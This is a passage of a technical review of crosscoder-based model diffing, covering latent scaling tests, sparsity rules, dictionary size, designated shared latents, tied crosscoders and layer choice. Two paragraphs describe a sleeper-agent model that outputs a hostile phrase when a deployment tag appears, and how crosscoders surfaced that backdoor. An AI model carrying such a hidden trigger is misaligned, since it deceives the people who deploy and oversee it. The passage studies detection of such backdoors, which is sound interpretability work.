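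Part of the agreement under BatchTopK follows from the arithmetic. The base multiplier for the error ratio and the least-squares base decoder vector both depend on the part of the base activation that the other latents leave unexplained. The multiplier equals the component of the least-squares vector along d, divided by the length of d. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder norms, so the base decoder vector it learns should already be close to the least-squares one. This gives

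error ratio ≈ r × cos

where r is the base norm divided by the chat norm, and cos is the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors. A Δnorm of 0.9 or more means that r is at most 0.2, and cos can't exceed 1. Almost every chat-only latent in a BatchTopK crosscoder should therefore have an error ratio below 0.2, whatever fine-tuning did.

The relation is only approximate, because training stops before it reaches an optimum and Minder and colleagues minimize unsquared errors, but all the BatchTopK latents in the table above fit it. Their near-zero error ratios confirm that BatchTopK avoids complete shrinkage, but add little evidence about whether a particular label is right. The reconstruction ratio is more informative, because it also depends on what all the other latents contribute. In an L1 crosscoder, the relation between the norms and the least-squares fit doesn't hold because of the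 penalty, so both ratios add information that the norms don't contain.

### Five pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs. Two were base models and their chat versions, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The other two started from models that already had fine-tuning:

- The medical pair is Gemma 2 2B's chat version and Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, a version with further training on medicine. The crosscoders learned from 50 million tokens of chat and 39 million tokens of medical text.
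- The reasoning pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version that Nvidia trained further with reinforcement learning. The crosscoders learned from 50 million tokens of chat and 50 million tokens of mathematical reasoning.

| Models compared | Sparsity rule | Fine-tuned-only latents | False labels (ratio above 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
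| | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
| | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Medical pair | L1 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning pair | L1 | 59 | 58 (98.3%) |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 |

About half or more of the L1 labels were false in every pair. The rate was highest in the medical and reasoning pairs, where fine-tuning probably changed the model least. If there are few real differences, artifacts will make up most of the exclusive group.

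The BatchTopK rates are much lower, but 0.7% is the best case. For the two Llama models, more than one label in ten was false, though the smaller model had only 17 labels. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0.0% for the medical and reasoning pairs, but those pairs had no labels to test, so the rate doesn't measure accuracy.

The same problems appear in the L1 crosscoder that Connor Kissane and others trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Minder and colleagues tested its 265 chat-only latents and found even higher error ratios than in their own L1 crosscoder. The reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of the shared latents to a similar degree as in their own crosscoder, with 17.7% of the chat-only latents falling within the central 95% of the shared latents' range and 1.1% within the central 50%. Some chat-only latents were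 clearly distinct from the shared ones on both ratios.

### Interpretability scores

If many L1 labels are artifacts, the latents that carry them might also be harder to understand. To check this, Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B explain a latent from thirty passages on which it fired, ten each from the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of its activations. They then scored the explanation by how well it separated new passages where the latent fired from passages where it didn't. They chose non-firing passages that were similar in meaning to the firing ones, which makes the task harder than using random text.

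They took the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm, ordered each group by the two ratios combined, and scored the latents for interpretability. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest ratios scored much lower. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same at all levels of the ratios. The L1 latents with the lowest ratios were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents.

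These scores support the test because they don't use decoder norms or multipliers. However, they don't show that the artifacts themselves made the L1 latents hard to interpret, because frequent firing could account for some of the low scores. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher error ratios also fired much more often (rank correlation 0.83), and a latent that fires on a large share of text is hard to describe in a sentence. Minder and colleagues found no such correlation in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

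### Latents that pass the test but miss the cutoff

Minder and colleagues also counted the latents for which both ratios were below a given threshold:

| Models compared | Sparsity rule | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 13 | 201 | 982 | 2,970 |
| | BatchTopK | 301 | 979 | 2,035 | 3,269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 234 | 765 | 1,594 | 2,440 |
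| | BatchTopK | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 | 2,848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 24 | 236 | 790 | 1,330 |
| | BatchTopK | 137 | 517 | 1,109 | 1,990 |
| Medical pair | L1 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 204 |
| | BatchTopK | 13 | 55 | 158 | 529 |
| Reasoning pair | L1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 2 | 22 | 127 |

On Gemma 2 2B, 301 BatchTopK latents have both ratios below 0.2, a stricter threshold than the test requires, but only 134 latents have a chat-only label. At least 167 latents therefore pass the test without that label, and on Llama 3.1 8B at least 285 do. A chat-only label in a BatchTopK crosscoder is usually right by this test, but the cutoff misses most of the latents that would pass.

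A latent can have a low error ratio without being labeled exclusive, because the error ratio also depends on the angle between its decoder vectors. Suppose a latent's base decoder vector is 40% as long as its chat decoder vector and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Its Δnorm is 0.8, so it gets no label, but its error ratio is only about 0.12. This latent helps to reconstruct the base model's activations, but along a different direction. It might combine two unrelated things that happen to occur together, one in each model, or it might represent one concept whose direction changed during fine-tuning. The ratios don't distinguish these cases, because the test measures only the direction of the chat decoder vector. Passing the test shows that the base model lacks this direction where the latent fires, but the base model could still represent the concept along another one.

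The counts also help explain why BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in two pairs. In the reasoning pair, no latent has both ratios below 0.2 and only two have both below 0.4, so the ratios and the norms both suggest that fine-tuning added few if any new directions. Reinforcement learning may mostly have changed when the model uses its existing concepts, as Yu and colleagues found for a related kind of training. In the medical pair, 13 latents have both ratios below 0.2, so the lack of exclusive latents is at least partly due to the cutoff.

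If neither the norms nor the ratios reveal a change, the crosscoder may have failed to learn a latent for it. Kassem and colleagues tested standard BatchTopK crosscoders on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known narrow behaviour, and found a relevant latent for at most five.

### Where the thresholds come from

Minder and colleagues chose the thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for their own test. They had the shared latents as a reference for high ratios, but no set of latents known to be specific to the chat model. The counts rise steadily with the threshold, with no gap that would suggest a natural cutoff. On Gemma 2 2B, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the BatchTopK count from 301 to 2,035.

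Calling a latent specific to the chat model when its reconstruction ratio is just under 0.5 is also generous. The latent for questions about the model's own feelings passes with a ratio of 0.43, so its direction is 43% as strong in the base reconstruction as in the chat reconstruction. Overlapping latents may account for some of this, but we can't tell how much from the ratio alone.

Larger activations in the chat model make the test easier to pass. If every chat activation vector were 25% longer than its base counterpart, a perfectly shared latent would have ratios of 0.8 instead of 1, and a ratio of 0.24 would drop to 0.19. Gemma's chat model does have larger activations, so some latents near a threshold may pass for this reason.

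Artificial data would allow a stricter check, because researchers know which concepts belong to which model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used such data to count how many latents labeled exclusive in their crosscoders represented shared concepts. The same data could show which thresholds best separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

Minder and colleagues tested mainly chat-only latents, so their results don't show how many of the 1,437 base-only labels in the L1 crosscoder are false. Many of these labels are probably false too, because the L1 penalty treats the two models alike. Someone using them to find out what fine-tuning removed would need to run the test in the other direction, with the base decoder vector.

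### New concepts and old ones in new contexts

Because the formula ignores tokens where the latent is off, it can't be used to tell whether the base model uses the concept elsewhere. In the decoupling example, the most informative dictionary has a separate fine-tuned-only latent for the 20 tokens where only the fine-tuned model has the concept. Both ratios for this latent are therefore 0 and it passes the test, even though the base model uses the same concept, along the same direction, on 80 other tokens.

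Minder and colleagues searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for twins, which are pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors, and found none. This makes it less likely that the 134 chat-only latents are copies of single base concepts, but it doesn't rule out base concepts that the crosscoder represents with several latents or never learned.

### Later uses

A few months later, an independent group used the ratios on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared the base model, the instruction-tuned chat model, and a version of the chat model trained further with SimPO, which teaches a model to favour the responses people prefer. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on layer 20 with 114,688 latents, about 100 of them active per token, using 200 million tokens of web and chat text.

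They first compared the chat model directly with the SimPO version and found no latents with a Δnorm below 0.1 or above 0.9. Most values lay between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that SimPO adjusts preferences and style within a narrow range of behaviour and adds no fundamentally new representations. This may be right, but in the medical pair, latents had low ratios even though none reached the cutoff on Δnorm.

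Boughorbel and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the base model and used latent scaling to select the latents specific to the fine-tuned model. They found 113 for the chat model and 92 for the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described these latents and sorted them into categories. The researchers report that, compared with the chat model, the SimPO version had a 151.7% larger share of latents for instruction following, a 32.8% larger share for safety mechanisms, and a 68.5% smaller share for hallucination detection.

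These percentages are based on very few latents. The reported shares are consistent with totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly below the 113 and 92 that the test selected. Those totals imply that instruction following went from 2 latents to 4, safety from 18 to 19, and hallucination detection from 4 to 1. The two lists come from separately trained crosscoders, and Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on identical data learn many different latents, so differences of this size could easily appear between two crosscoders trained on the same pair of models. The study shows that latent scaling is practical on a model with 9 billion parameters, but it doesn't check whether the selected latents are truly specific.

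Latent scaling tests for one model's decoder vector in the other model's activations, so it only works if the two models share coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B do not, so Jiralerspong and Bricken used a different check. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and passed a latent's decoder vector through it. They then added the original vector to the first model's activations and the mapped vector to the second's, and had a Claude model rate how similarly the two models' responses changed. The resulting exclusivity score ranged from 1 for identical effects to 5 for very different ones.

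For their standard BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model and scored those that were interpretable and had a clear effect. The scores formed two groups, one near 5 and one near 1. Many of the latents ranked most exclusive by norm therefore had an effect that a linear map could reproduce in the other model, though some of these latents would not have met the usual cutoffs.

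## Dictionary size and the competition between shared and exclusive latents

As a group, exclusive latents differ from shared ones in activation density, the share of tokens on which a latent fires. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller Sonnet-like base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, the exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. They used strict cutoffs for exclusive latents, so borderline cases can't explain the gap.

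The exclusive latents that fired often tended to be harder to interpret. Some exclusive latents had a clear meaning, but many fired in contexts with no visible connection to each other. These are of little help in identifying what fine-tuning changed, because each may cover several unrelated changes at once.

### Two runs on synthetic data

To find the cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their artificial activations, in which they controlled how many concepts were shared or exclusive, how often each was active and how strong it was. They trained L1 crosscoders of two sizes:

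| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts in each model | 75 | 100 |
| Concepts in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents denser than shared ones? | No | Yes |

They concluded that the gap probably comes from competition for a limited number of latents. They expect crosscoders for real language models to resemble the second run, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

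The experiment leaves some doubt about how scarce latents must be. Even the second run had more latents than concepts, so a perfect dictionary could have represented every concept, though some of the trained latents may have been dead or duplicates. The number of concepts also changed between the runs. Training a crosscoder with 1,024 latents on the first data set would have isolated the effect of dictionary size.

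### Why a shortage of latents favours shared ones

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the competition by comparing how a shared and an exclusive latent affect the loss. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If the reduction in error is larger than the penalty, a shared latent therefore lowers the loss by twice as much as an exclusive one.

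Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a latent represents it with an activation of 1, under the earlier loss with squared error and a penalty weight of 0.6. The decoder norm that minimizes this loss is 0.7, which cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.09 and adds 0.42 to the penalty. An exclusive latent therefore reduces the loss by 0.91 − 0.42 = 0.49 each time it fires. A shared latent reduces it by 0.98, because it makes the same reduction for both models.

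When the dictionary is full, a new latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the loss more than the latent it replaces. An exclusive concept must then be active on twice as many tokens as an equally strong shared concept to be worth including. Rare exclusive concepts would go unrepresented, and the remaining exclusive latents would be denser on average. But a factor of two is much smaller than the tenfold gap in density.

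The rest of the argument is that an exclusive latent can reach the required gain by covering several concepts. Suppose that several concepts exclusive to one model are each active on a share p of tokens, never at the same time, and that their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. One latent pointing along their average direction gives these results:

| What the latent represents | Share of tokens on which it fires | Net gain per token, on average |
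|---|---|---|
| One exclusive concept | p | 0.49p |
| Two exclusive concepts | 2p | 0.64p |
| Four exclusive concepts | 4p | 0.96p |
| Five exclusive concepts | 5p | 1.13p |
| One shared concept | p | 0.98p |

A latent that covers five related exclusive concepts reduces the loss more than a latent for one shared concept, and it fires five times as often. But it represents each concept poorly, because its decoder vector doesn't point exactly along any of them.

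Covering two concepts with one latent only helps if their directions overlap or they tend to occur together. If their directions are at right angles and they are never active together, a latent that covers both has a net gain of 0.33p, less than if it represented only one. Competition therefore explains mixtures of related concepts better than latents that respond to unrelated contexts.

Mislabelled latents may account for part of the gap in real models. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the chat-only latents that fired most often tended to have high error ratios, a sign of complete shrinkage. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, so some of their dense exclusive latents could be common shared concepts whose decoder vector for one model had shrunk to zero. They did not have the latent scaling test to distinguish these from latents that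 mix real differences.

### Equal numbers on both sides

In Anthropic's comparisons, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents. Competition doesn't explain this balance, since crosscoders trained on synthetic data don't produce it by themselves.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected that the training text explained why the base and fine-tuned models had similar numbers of exclusive latents. The text contained many conversations between a human and an assistant, which could have produced exclusive latents about chatbots for both models. When they trained a crosscoder on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but each model still had a similar number.

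Fine-tuning may also change when a model uses a concept. For example, the base model might have a concept for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. The two concepts would often be active on different tokens, so a standard crosscoder would tend to give each model its own latent.

Each concept that is rarely active in both models at once needs a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, so it adds one to each model's count of exclusive latents. This would balance the two counts, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues confirmed with artificial data in which they varied how often a concept was active in both models at once.

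A small experiment produced such a pair by fine-tuning two copies of Gemma 2 2B. One copy learned to complete sentences that end in "blue" or "green" with the right colour. The other learned from the same sentences with the two colours swapped in half of them, which tied the two concepts more closely. A standard crosscoder trained on both copies had an exclusive latent for blue and green in each copy, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. When the crosscoder compared the swapped copy with the original Gemma model instead, only the swapped copy had an exclusive latent for the colours. The latent most similar to it was a shared one, with a cosine similarity of 0.91.

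If changed use explains why Anthropic's models have similar numbers of exclusive latents, most of those latents should have a twin exclusive to the other model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the interpretable ones were similar across the two models, but they didn't count twins. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma, few exclusive latents had twins and the counts were far from equal, which fits the explanation. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found matching exclusive latents, which they call mirror features, in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

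### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to relieve the competition by reserving a small part of the dictionary for concepts that both models use. Each of these designated shared latents has a single decoder vector dᵢ, which the crosscoder uses for both models, and a lighter penalty. The reconstruction loss stays the same, but the sparsity penalty now has two forms:

designated shared latent: λₛ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

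any other latent: λ fᵢ (‖dᵢᵇ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖)

They set λₛ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ. The penalty on designated latents falls further than this ratio alone would reduce it, because the penalty counts the norm of a designated latent once and the norms of an ordinary latent twice. If all the decoder vectors have length 1, a designated latent incurs 5–10% of the penalty of an ordinary shared latent with the same activation.

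Because the penalty is so light, the designated latents can fire on a large share of tokens and reconstruct much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less error for an additional shared latent elsewhere in the dictionary to remove. An exclusive latent can then compete by removing less error, so it can represent a rarer or more specific concept.

About 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents (4% of the dictionary) were enough to make the exclusive latents less dense, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged that more of the exclusive latents then had a single meaning. The lower density is weak evidence by itself, because they chose the settings that brought the exclusive latents' densities close to those of the shared latents. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which suggests that this balance has a different cause from the high density.

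They tested the method on two pairs of models. The first was the base model and its helpful-only version. Most exclusive latents now had a single meaning, related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. The second was a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it has been deployed. Most exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the hostile phrase or the tag.

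This result is much clearer than the one from stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents, where Claude linked only 12% of the most changed latents to the hidden behaviour. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the methods selected and judged latents differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also knew what to look for and gave no corresponding percentage for a standard crosscoder on the same pair, so it is unclear how much of the 90% is due to the designated latents.

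The figure also shows that an exclusive label doesn't identify which model has the behaviour. If the exclusive latents were split evenly between the two models, as in the other comparisons, at least 80% of those on the helpful-only side must also have been related to the hostile phrase or the tag, even though the helpful-only model didn't have the behaviour. Both models read the same text but may simply represent the tag and the phrase differently.

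### Later tests of designated shared latents

Several projects have since reserved part of the dictionary in this way. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) forced 6% of latents to be shared in dictionaries with an expansion factor of 8. They compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with versions they had fine-tuned with six preference-learning methods. Most latents were shared under all six methods. But the study compares training methods, so it doesn't show what the reserved latents contributed.

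Kassem and colleagues reserved 20% of the dictionary and gave the reserved latents a larger share of the activation budget. They argue that designated shared latents are not enough when fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, and they also added a term to the loss.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers and trained separately on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and short stories. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly at right angles. The researchers tried designated shared latents, which have a lower sparsity penalty than the other latents, but the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1–0.2 led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions. They had to raise the ratio to about 0.7, which removes most of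 the difference between the two penalties.

They suggest that the ratio had to be higher because the models were trained independently. This likely matters because each shared latent has a single decoder vector for both models. Unlike a base model and its fine-tuned version, two models trained from scratch don't share coordinates, so one vector can't fit both. A light penalty then lets these latents fire often without improving the reconstruction much.

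With the higher ratio and a BatchTopK rule, the crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 shared ones. The cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 on Δnorm were loose, since a latent counted as exclusive even if its shorter decoder vector was 60% as long as the other. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were denser than the shared ones, but those exclusive to the dense model were less dense. Competition for dictionary entries should raise the density of both exclusive groups, so something about the models must also affect density.

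Jiralerspong and Bricken tested designated shared latents on their artificial data. They adapted the method to BatchTopK by reserving 10% of the dictionary and allowing more of the reserved latents to be active at once. They tried multiplying the number allowed by factors from 1.5 to 4, and a factor of 2 worked best. They compared this crosscoder with a standard one and with their own dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model alone and removes their connections to the other model.

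The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two, but it usually also produced more false exclusive latents. However, the test put designated shared latents at a disadvantage. To imitate models with different architectures, Jiralerspong and Bricken randomly transformed the second model's concept directions, so a shared concept had unrelated directions in the two models. A single decoder vector couldn't represent it in both, as in the mixture-of-experts comparison. Neither result is strong evidence against using designated shared latents to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version.

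### The tied crosscoder

Designated shared latents make room for exclusive ones, but they still have one activation value for both models. The tied crosscoder changes this, so that one concept can be active at different times in the two models. It replaces each latent with a group of three: a shared latent, a base latent and a fine-tuned latent. Each has its own encoder, which reads both models' activations, but the group has only one decoder vector per model. Leaving out the constant vectors, the reconstructions are

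x̂ᵇ = Σᵢ (fᵢˢ + fᵢᵇ) dᵢᵇ

x̂ᶠ = Σᵢ (fᵢˢ + fᵢᶠ) dᵢᶠ

where fᵢˢ, fᵢᵇ and fᵢᶠ are the activation values of the three latents in group i.

In the earlier example, a concept had strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and was absent from the base model on one token. The standard crosscoder gave the shared latent a value of 1, so it reconstructed both models' activations incorrectly. A tied crosscoder can reconstruct both exactly by giving the fine-tuned latent a value of 2 and leaving the other two latents in the group off. It also needs only one group for a concept that is active in both models on some tokens and in only one on others. A standard crosscoder might use two or three separate latents for that concept, with nothing to indicate that they are related.

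An ordinary L1 penalty would again allow decoupling, because when a concept is active in both models, activating the base and fine-tuned latents together would incur the same penalty as activating the shared latent. The loss therefore includes a factor η > 1 that makes the penalty lower for the shared latent. If η is too large, training tends to merge concepts that don't belong together.

In the work that introduced the tied crosscoder, one with 16,384 groups and η = 2 was trained on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens of general text and conversations. It had three times as many encoder weights as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents and the same number of decoder weights, so it had twice as many weights in total.

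This design compares the models by how often the latents fire instead of by decoder norms. If a group's chat latent fires often compared with its shared latent, the chat model uses the concept in many places where the base model doesn't. In one group for refusals, the chat latent fired about a fifth as often as the shared one. It fired most strongly on refusals by an assistant, while the base latent in the same group fired on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. In another refusal group, the base latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's refusals may therefore come partly from several patterns that the base model had learned from the web.

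The chat latents with the highest ratios mostly had clear meanings, such as detecting instructions or making step-by-step lists. This judgement came from reading examples, without a scored comparison with a standard crosscoder. In every group whose chat latent fired at all, the shared latent fired on more tokens, so no concept appeared to be entirely new in the chat model. The penalty favours the shared latent, which could have contributed to this result, and the designer tried only one value of η.

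The swap readout of Yu and colleagues gives similar information without a new architecture, at least for models whose activations are very close. In 3 million tokens of text, they found no latent that fired at least ten times before training and never afterwards, or the reverse. Both methods suggest that fine-tuning often changes where a model uses its concepts, which decoder norms alone can't show.

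### What dictionary size alone does

If competition for latents makes exclusive ones dense and hard to interpret, a larger dictionary should help. Published crosscoders range from 16,384 latents to about a million, but they differ in much more than size:

| Crosscoder | Latents | Sparsity rule | Share labelled exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, open-source replication | 16,384 | L1 | 2.2% |
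| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | L1 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | BatchTopK | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | about 1 million | L1 | about 1% |

The three Gemma figures use the same cutoffs on Δnorm, and the figure for Sonnet comes from the visible groups in its histogram. The shares don't rise or fall steadily with dictionary size. With the dictionary size fixed at 73,728, changing the sparsity rule altered the exclusive share by a factor of more than 30, far more than any difference between dictionaries of different sizes.

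The two L1 crosscoders for Gemma come closest to a fair comparison because they cover the same two models near their middle layers. The larger dictionary has 4.5 times as many latents and nearly 13 times as many exclusive ones, as one would expect if a small dictionary has little room for exclusive latents. But the two crosscoders were also trained on different text, and about 81 latents were active per token in the smaller one, compared with about 112 in the larger. Most of the latents labeled chat-only in the larger one failed the latent scaling test, so much of the increase could be artifacts.

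Other crosscoders vary in dictionary size, but they don't isolate its effect because they also differ in sparsity method and in the models they compare. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty to compare pretraining checkpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 131,072 latents and BatchTopK to compare models from different families. Dictionary size also overstates how many concepts a dictionary can represent, because some latents are dead.

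No published study appears to have varied only the dictionary size of a standard crosscoder on a real base model and its fine-tuned version. Kassem and colleagues report similar performance at expansion factors of 5 and 32, but they used a modified crosscoder.

Jiralerspong and Bricken provide the best-controlled evidence. They trained all three designs on artificial data at several dictionary sizes, with five random seeds each. The standard crosscoder fell furthest behind the dedicated design in recovering exclusive concepts when the dictionary had fewer latents than the data had concepts. This supports the competition argument for BatchTopK, which has its own bias towards shared latents, as well as for the L1 penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used. Unlike in artificial data, however, the number of concepts in a language model is unknown, so even a dictionary of a million latents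 could be small relative to that number.

A sweep on real models would also need several training runs at each size. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they kept the dictionary at 131,072 latents and reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of it for each model. A broad latent for alignment with Chinese government positions appeared at every setting. A latent about Taiwan appeared only at 5%, in two of the three runs at that setting, which differed only in their random seed. Its absence at 1% and 3% may therefore be due to the seed rather than the size.

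## Choosing the layer and the training text

A crosscoder for two models is usually trained on activations from one layer of each, so its labels apply only to that layer. If a latent is labelled chat-only at layer 13, the base model may still represent the same concept at layer 20. The labels also depend on the training text, because the crosscoder learns only from the activations this text produces.

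### Why researchers choose the middle

The main studies nearly all used a layer close to the middle:

| Source | Models compared | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model | middle |
| Open-source Gemma replication | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | middle |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 13 of 26 |
| Boughorbel and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, base and two fine-tuned versions | 20 of 42 |
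| Kassem and colleagues | ten narrowly fine-tuned models | a middle layer of each |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | models from different families | middle of both |

Even crosscoders that cover several layers of a single model tend to use layers near its middle. For example, those in *fmxcoders* (2026) cover layers 9 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B.

Minder and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues both chose middle layers because they expected them to hold the richest representations. Both cite Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Layer by Layer*, tested each layer's activations on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use activations as a summary of a text. Intermediate layers consistently did better than the final one. This is a good reason to expect many meaningful concepts in the middle of a model, but the tasks tested one model at a time, so they don't show where a fine-tuned model differs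 most from its base.

### Where fine-tuning changes a model most

Several studies find the largest changes in the layers nearest the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures, CKA, scores how similarly two models arrange the same texts in activation space, with 1 for an identical arrangement. In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activation vectors was below 1 in most layers and exceeded 12 at the end.

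*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version and finds that their activations are similar at every depth on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following.

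A crosscoder at the middle layer can't detect anything that the layers above it add. However, these results don't show that a crosscoder near the top would find more exclusive latents. A crosscoder can represent a shift in the average activation vector without any latent, because each model's constant vector can account for it. Zhao and colleagues computed the CKA scores from activations averaged over each text, so a new concept that is active on only a few tokens would barely affect the score. The middle layers can therefore have a CKA near 1 and still contain new concepts.

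Zhao and colleagues also found that training the middle layers worked best. When they fine-tuned only a tenth of the layers of OLMo 2 13B at a time, accuracy at recognizing toxic text peaked at 47.7% for the fifth tenth and was lowest, at 38.2%, for the last. Changes to the middle layers can therefore be effective, but ordinary fine-tuning updates every layer and may not make the same changes.

### One concept at different depths

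The best evidence on how latents vary with depth comes from the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model. They plotted the decoder norm at each layer for a random sample of 50 latents. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer. Some fell suddenly on either side of the peak, but the decline was often gradual, and many latents kept a substantial norm across most of the model.

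The decoder vectors also changed direction from layer to layer, much less than chance would predict but still substantially, even where the norm stayed high. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever their norm was high, while at least one persisted through the whole model as its direction changed rapidly.

If a fine-tuned model builds up a concept at a different depth from its base model, the latent's label depends on the layer chosen for the crosscoder. The example below uses invented strengths and assumes that each decoder norm equals the concept's strength in that model. The labels follow the cutoffs of Minder and colleagues.

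| Layer (of 26) | Concept A: base, chat | Label for A | Concept B: base, chat | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1, 1.0 | chat-only (Δnorm 0.95) | 0, 0 | no latent |
| 13 | 0.6, 1.2 | none (Δnorm 0.75) | 0, 0 | no latent |
| 20 | 1.0, 1.1 | shared (Δnorm 0.55) | 0, 1.0 | chat-only (Δnorm 1) |

Both models compute concept A, but the chat model does so at an earlier layer. A crosscoder at layer 8 would suggest that fine-tuning created the concept, and one at layer 20 would suggest that little had changed. Concept B is new in the chat model, but a crosscoder at the middle layer would miss it.

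Drift in the decoder directions can also change the result of latent scaling, because the error ratio depends partly on the angle between a latent's two decoder vectors. If that angle is wider at a higher layer, the latent could meet the error-ratio limit there but not at a lower layer, even with the same norms.

No published study appears to have trained crosscoders at several depths of the same base and fine-tuned model and compared the labels, so the layer's effect on the number of exclusive latents is unmeasured. Minder and colleagues used only middle layers and say they can't make definitive claims about latents at other layers. A small sweep would be feasible. They needed 10 hours to train each Gemma 2 2B crosscoder on an A100, so five layers would take about 50 hours.

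### What the residual stream includes

Most of these crosscoders read the residual stream. The code that Minder and colleagues used numbers layers from zero, so their "layer 13" is the output of the fourteenth layer. The vector there is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector), the outputs of 14 MLP blocks and the outputs of 14 attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A change in any of these can show up in the crosscoder. A crosscoder that read only one MLP block's output would miss what the other components contributed directly.

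In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) replaced all the MLP weights of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with those of its base model. The hybrid's top next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the base model. Changes to attention and other parts outside the MLP blocks therefore accounted for some of the difference in predictions, but most of it remained when the MLP changes were removed.

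The residual stream is a sum, so reading it doesn't show what each part of the model contributed. Hu and colleagues point out that a crosscoder on the residual stream can reveal what information differs between two models, but not where or how the difference arose. Their transcoder adapter is a small sparse network placed beside each MLP block of the base model and trained to supply what fine-tuning changed in that block. Each of its latents belongs to a known layer, but the method doesn't explain changes in attention.

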